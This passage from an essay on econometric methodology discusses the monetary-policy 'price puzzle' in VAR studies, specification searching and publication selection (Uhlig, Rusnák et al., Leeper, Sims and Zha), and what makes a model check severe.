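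Sims suggested that the VAR leaves out something the central bank knows. Suppose the bank learns of an oil shortage that will add 2 points to inflation. It raises its interest rate by 1 point, which takes 0.5 points off inflation, so inflation still rises by 1.5 points. In a VAR that omits information about the shortage, the rate rise looks like a shock. If most unexplained rate rises are of this kind, the estimated effect of a one-point rise on inflation will be near +1.5 points, when the true effect is −0.5.

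Sims added an index of commodity prices, which react quickly to such news. The rate changes that remain unexplained are then more likely to be real policy shocks. Adding the index made the puzzle smaller in his own VARs and became standard practice. The lecture notes *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) still teach it and advise that the price of oil alone is usually not enough.

Adding commodity prices to a VAR removes the price puzzle less often than its popularity suggests. Rusnák, Havránek and Horváth (2011), in *How to Solve the Price Puzzle?*, collected the results of 70 published VAR studies. Prices were higher three months after a monetary tightening in 104 of 208 estimates. Of the 125 estimates that included commodity prices, 61 showed the puzzle, about the same share as in the rest. These raw counts don't adjust for other differences between the studies.

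Michael Hanson tested this explanation in *The price puzzle reconsidered* (2004). If commodity prices help because they contain news about inflation, variables that forecast inflation better should also be better at removing the puzzle. He found little correlation between how well a variable forecast inflation and how well it removed the puzzle. He also found the puzzle mainly in data from 1959 to 1979, where commodity prices could not remove it. Paolo Giordani has argued that commodity prices help mostly because they carry information about how far output is from the economy's capacity.

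There are other explanations for the early decades. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* attributes the puzzle to the Federal Reserve raising rates too little in response to inflation. *Occasionally Misspecified* points out that the Fed was steering the money supply for part of the period, so the interest rate was a poor measure of its policy.

The price rise may be real. Firms borrow to pay for production, so higher interest rates raise their costs, which they may pass on to customers. Marvin Barth and Valerie Ramey presented evidence for this "cost channel" in 2002. According to Rusnák and colleagues, later studies with DSGE models found that it plays only a minor role. But an economist who rejects every model in which prices rise after a tightening would miss the cost channel even if it were strong enough to raise prices.

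### Keeping the results that look right

Uhlig (2005), in *What are the effects of monetary policy on output?*, describes how economists come to prefer some specifications over others. Conventional wisdom holds that a monetary tightening raises the interest rate, lowers prices and reduces output. If a specification gives a different result, economists call that result a puzzle and keep looking. Uhlig warns of a danger that "the literature just gets out what has been stuck in", with numbers attached. He credits John Cochrane with pointing out this circularity in 1994.

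Uhlig estimated a conventional VAR on US data from 1965 to 2003, and most of its responses matched what undergraduate textbooks predict. He wrote that this was no accident, because economists had already searched over the order of the variables and which series to include. Prices still rose at first after a monetary tightening, even though he had included commodity prices.

Trying several specifications can produce a plausible response by chance. Suppose monetary policy has no effect on prices, so that each specification is equally likely to show a rise or a fall. If an economist tries five unrelated specifications, the chance that at least one shows a fall is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. The true chance is lower because real specifications use the same data and tend to agree more often, but a reader who sees only the chosen specification cannot tell how many others were tried.

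Rusnák and colleagues looked for such selection. If researchers reported everything, imprecise estimates would scatter evenly on both sides of the precise ones. They found too many imprecise estimates showing large falls in prices. A simple average of all the estimates implies that a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers prices by 0.56 per cent after three years. The estimates corrected for selection show prices rising at first and later falling by at most 0.02 per cent. The evidence of selection was statistically significant at 18 and 36 months but not at shorter horizons. This fits the idea that journals tolerate a short-run puzzle, while few economists would believe a long-run one. Rusnák and colleagues advise some caution about the method, because estimates of impulse responses are often asymmetrical even without selection.

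They then adjusted for features of the studies that economists often criticise, such as leaving out commodity prices or the output gap. The puzzle disappeared, and prices fell after the tightening, with the largest fall, 0.33 per cent, coming after half a year. They conclude that the puzzle comes mostly from misspecified models. That may be right, but economists began to criticise some of those features partly because they produced the puzzle, so the adjustment partly depends on the expected answer.

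Uhlig's remedy was to state his expectations openly and impose none on output, the response he wanted to measure. He considered only policy shocks after which, for six months, prices and banks' nonborrowed reserves do not rise and the interest rate does not fall. The response of output was ambiguous. With a probability of two thirds, it stayed within 0.2 per cent of zero throughout the following five years. He notes that his method avoids the price puzzle "by construction", so the fall in prices he reports is not evidence that prices fall after such a shock. His finding about output is more informative, because the method allowed output to rise or fall.

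Uhlig's result still depends on his other assumptions. Arias, Caldara and Rubio-Ramírez (2016), in *The Systematic Component of Monetary Policy in SVARs*, also left the response of output unrestricted, but they restricted how the central bank reacts to the economy instead of how prices and reserves react to the bank. They found that output falls after a monetary tightening.

### Theory is evidence too

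Leeper, Sims and Zha (1996), in *What Does Monetary Policy Do?*, defend using plausibility to choose among models. Because data alone cannot distinguish between observationally equivalent models, they treat economists' knowledge of how economies work as a further source of information. They openly concentrated on results without implausible responses, such as a strong rise in prices or output after a monetary tightening. They could have written these beliefs into the model as mathematical restrictions, which would have required much more computation, but they did not consider that approach more disciplined.

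They add that economists routinely adjust their models until they fit the data and give reasonable results, and that there is "nothing unscientific or dishonest about this". They think it would be dishonest, however, to hide a model that fits much better, or one that fits about as well but supports another reasonable interpretation.

Theory can also lead to a conclusion that nobody assumed. Leeper and colleagues consider data in which interest rates and prices mostly move in the same direction. If a policy shock moves them in opposite directions, and shocks are uncorrelated, then policy shocks cannot have caused much of the variation in either, whichever of the equivalent versions of the model is correct.

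Their defence is convincing as a reason for choosing a model. If an economist has good reason to believe that tightening lowers prices, a model that implies the opposite probably has a fault, and missing information, as Sims proposed, was a sensible explanation to investigate. But if she picks a model because prices fall in it, the fall is an assumption, and reporting it as a finding would count the same evidence twice. Leeper and colleagues also consider a good fit neither surprising nor strong evidence for their interpretation, because their models place few restrictions on the data.

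### What makes a check severe

The strength of the evidence from passing a check depends on how often a wrong model would pass it. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is as likely to be right as wrong, and a right model would pass a check 95 per cent of the time. If a wrong model would also pass 95 per cent of the time, her confidence in the model stays at 50 per cent after it passes. If a wrong model would pass only 20 per cent of the time, her confidence rises to 83 per cent. The second check is called severe because a wrong model would probably fail it.

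A plausible response supports a model only if the model could have failed to produce it, so the expected answer cannot be part of the model's design. The constant signs in the democracy model probably do not meet this condition, and neither do the falling prices in Uhlig's. Building in a belief can still be a good idea, as Dale's law was for the networks that predicted the effects of silencing parts of a mouse's brain. The evidence for those networks came from the mice's behaviour, which the law did not determine.

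The researcher should also state the response she expects before she sees the results. A rule that a response must keep its sign unless theory predicts a reversal is reasonable, but only if she lists the predicted reversals beforehand. Otherwise she can explain away a reversal in a model she likes and count it against a rival. Reporting every specification she tried also helps.

Hanson's test of the commodity-price explanation was severe because the explanation implied a correlation he could check in the data. He found that the correlation was weak. The test of river models with two estimates of evaporation was also severe, because physics determined beforehand how the predictions should differ.

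The democracy study contains some evidence of this better sort. Its equations don't determine when the influence parameters change, so the model could have put the changes in the wrong years. Albania's parameters fell sharply between 1991 and 1993, as communist institutions collapsed. Mexico's shifted modestly around 2000, when single-party rule ended, and those for the United States hardly moved. However, the ratings themselves change at such moments, so a model with the wrong links might also find the right dates. Zaytsev and colleagues also matched the changes to historical events after estimating them, and the data may begin so close to Albania's transition that the earliest estimates rest on very few years.

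A more demanding test would use simulated countries, with records as short and noisy as the real ones, built so that a rise in one indicator lowers another. If the model's weights and influence parameters are never negative, it will miss that effect, and its responses will look as smooth as before.
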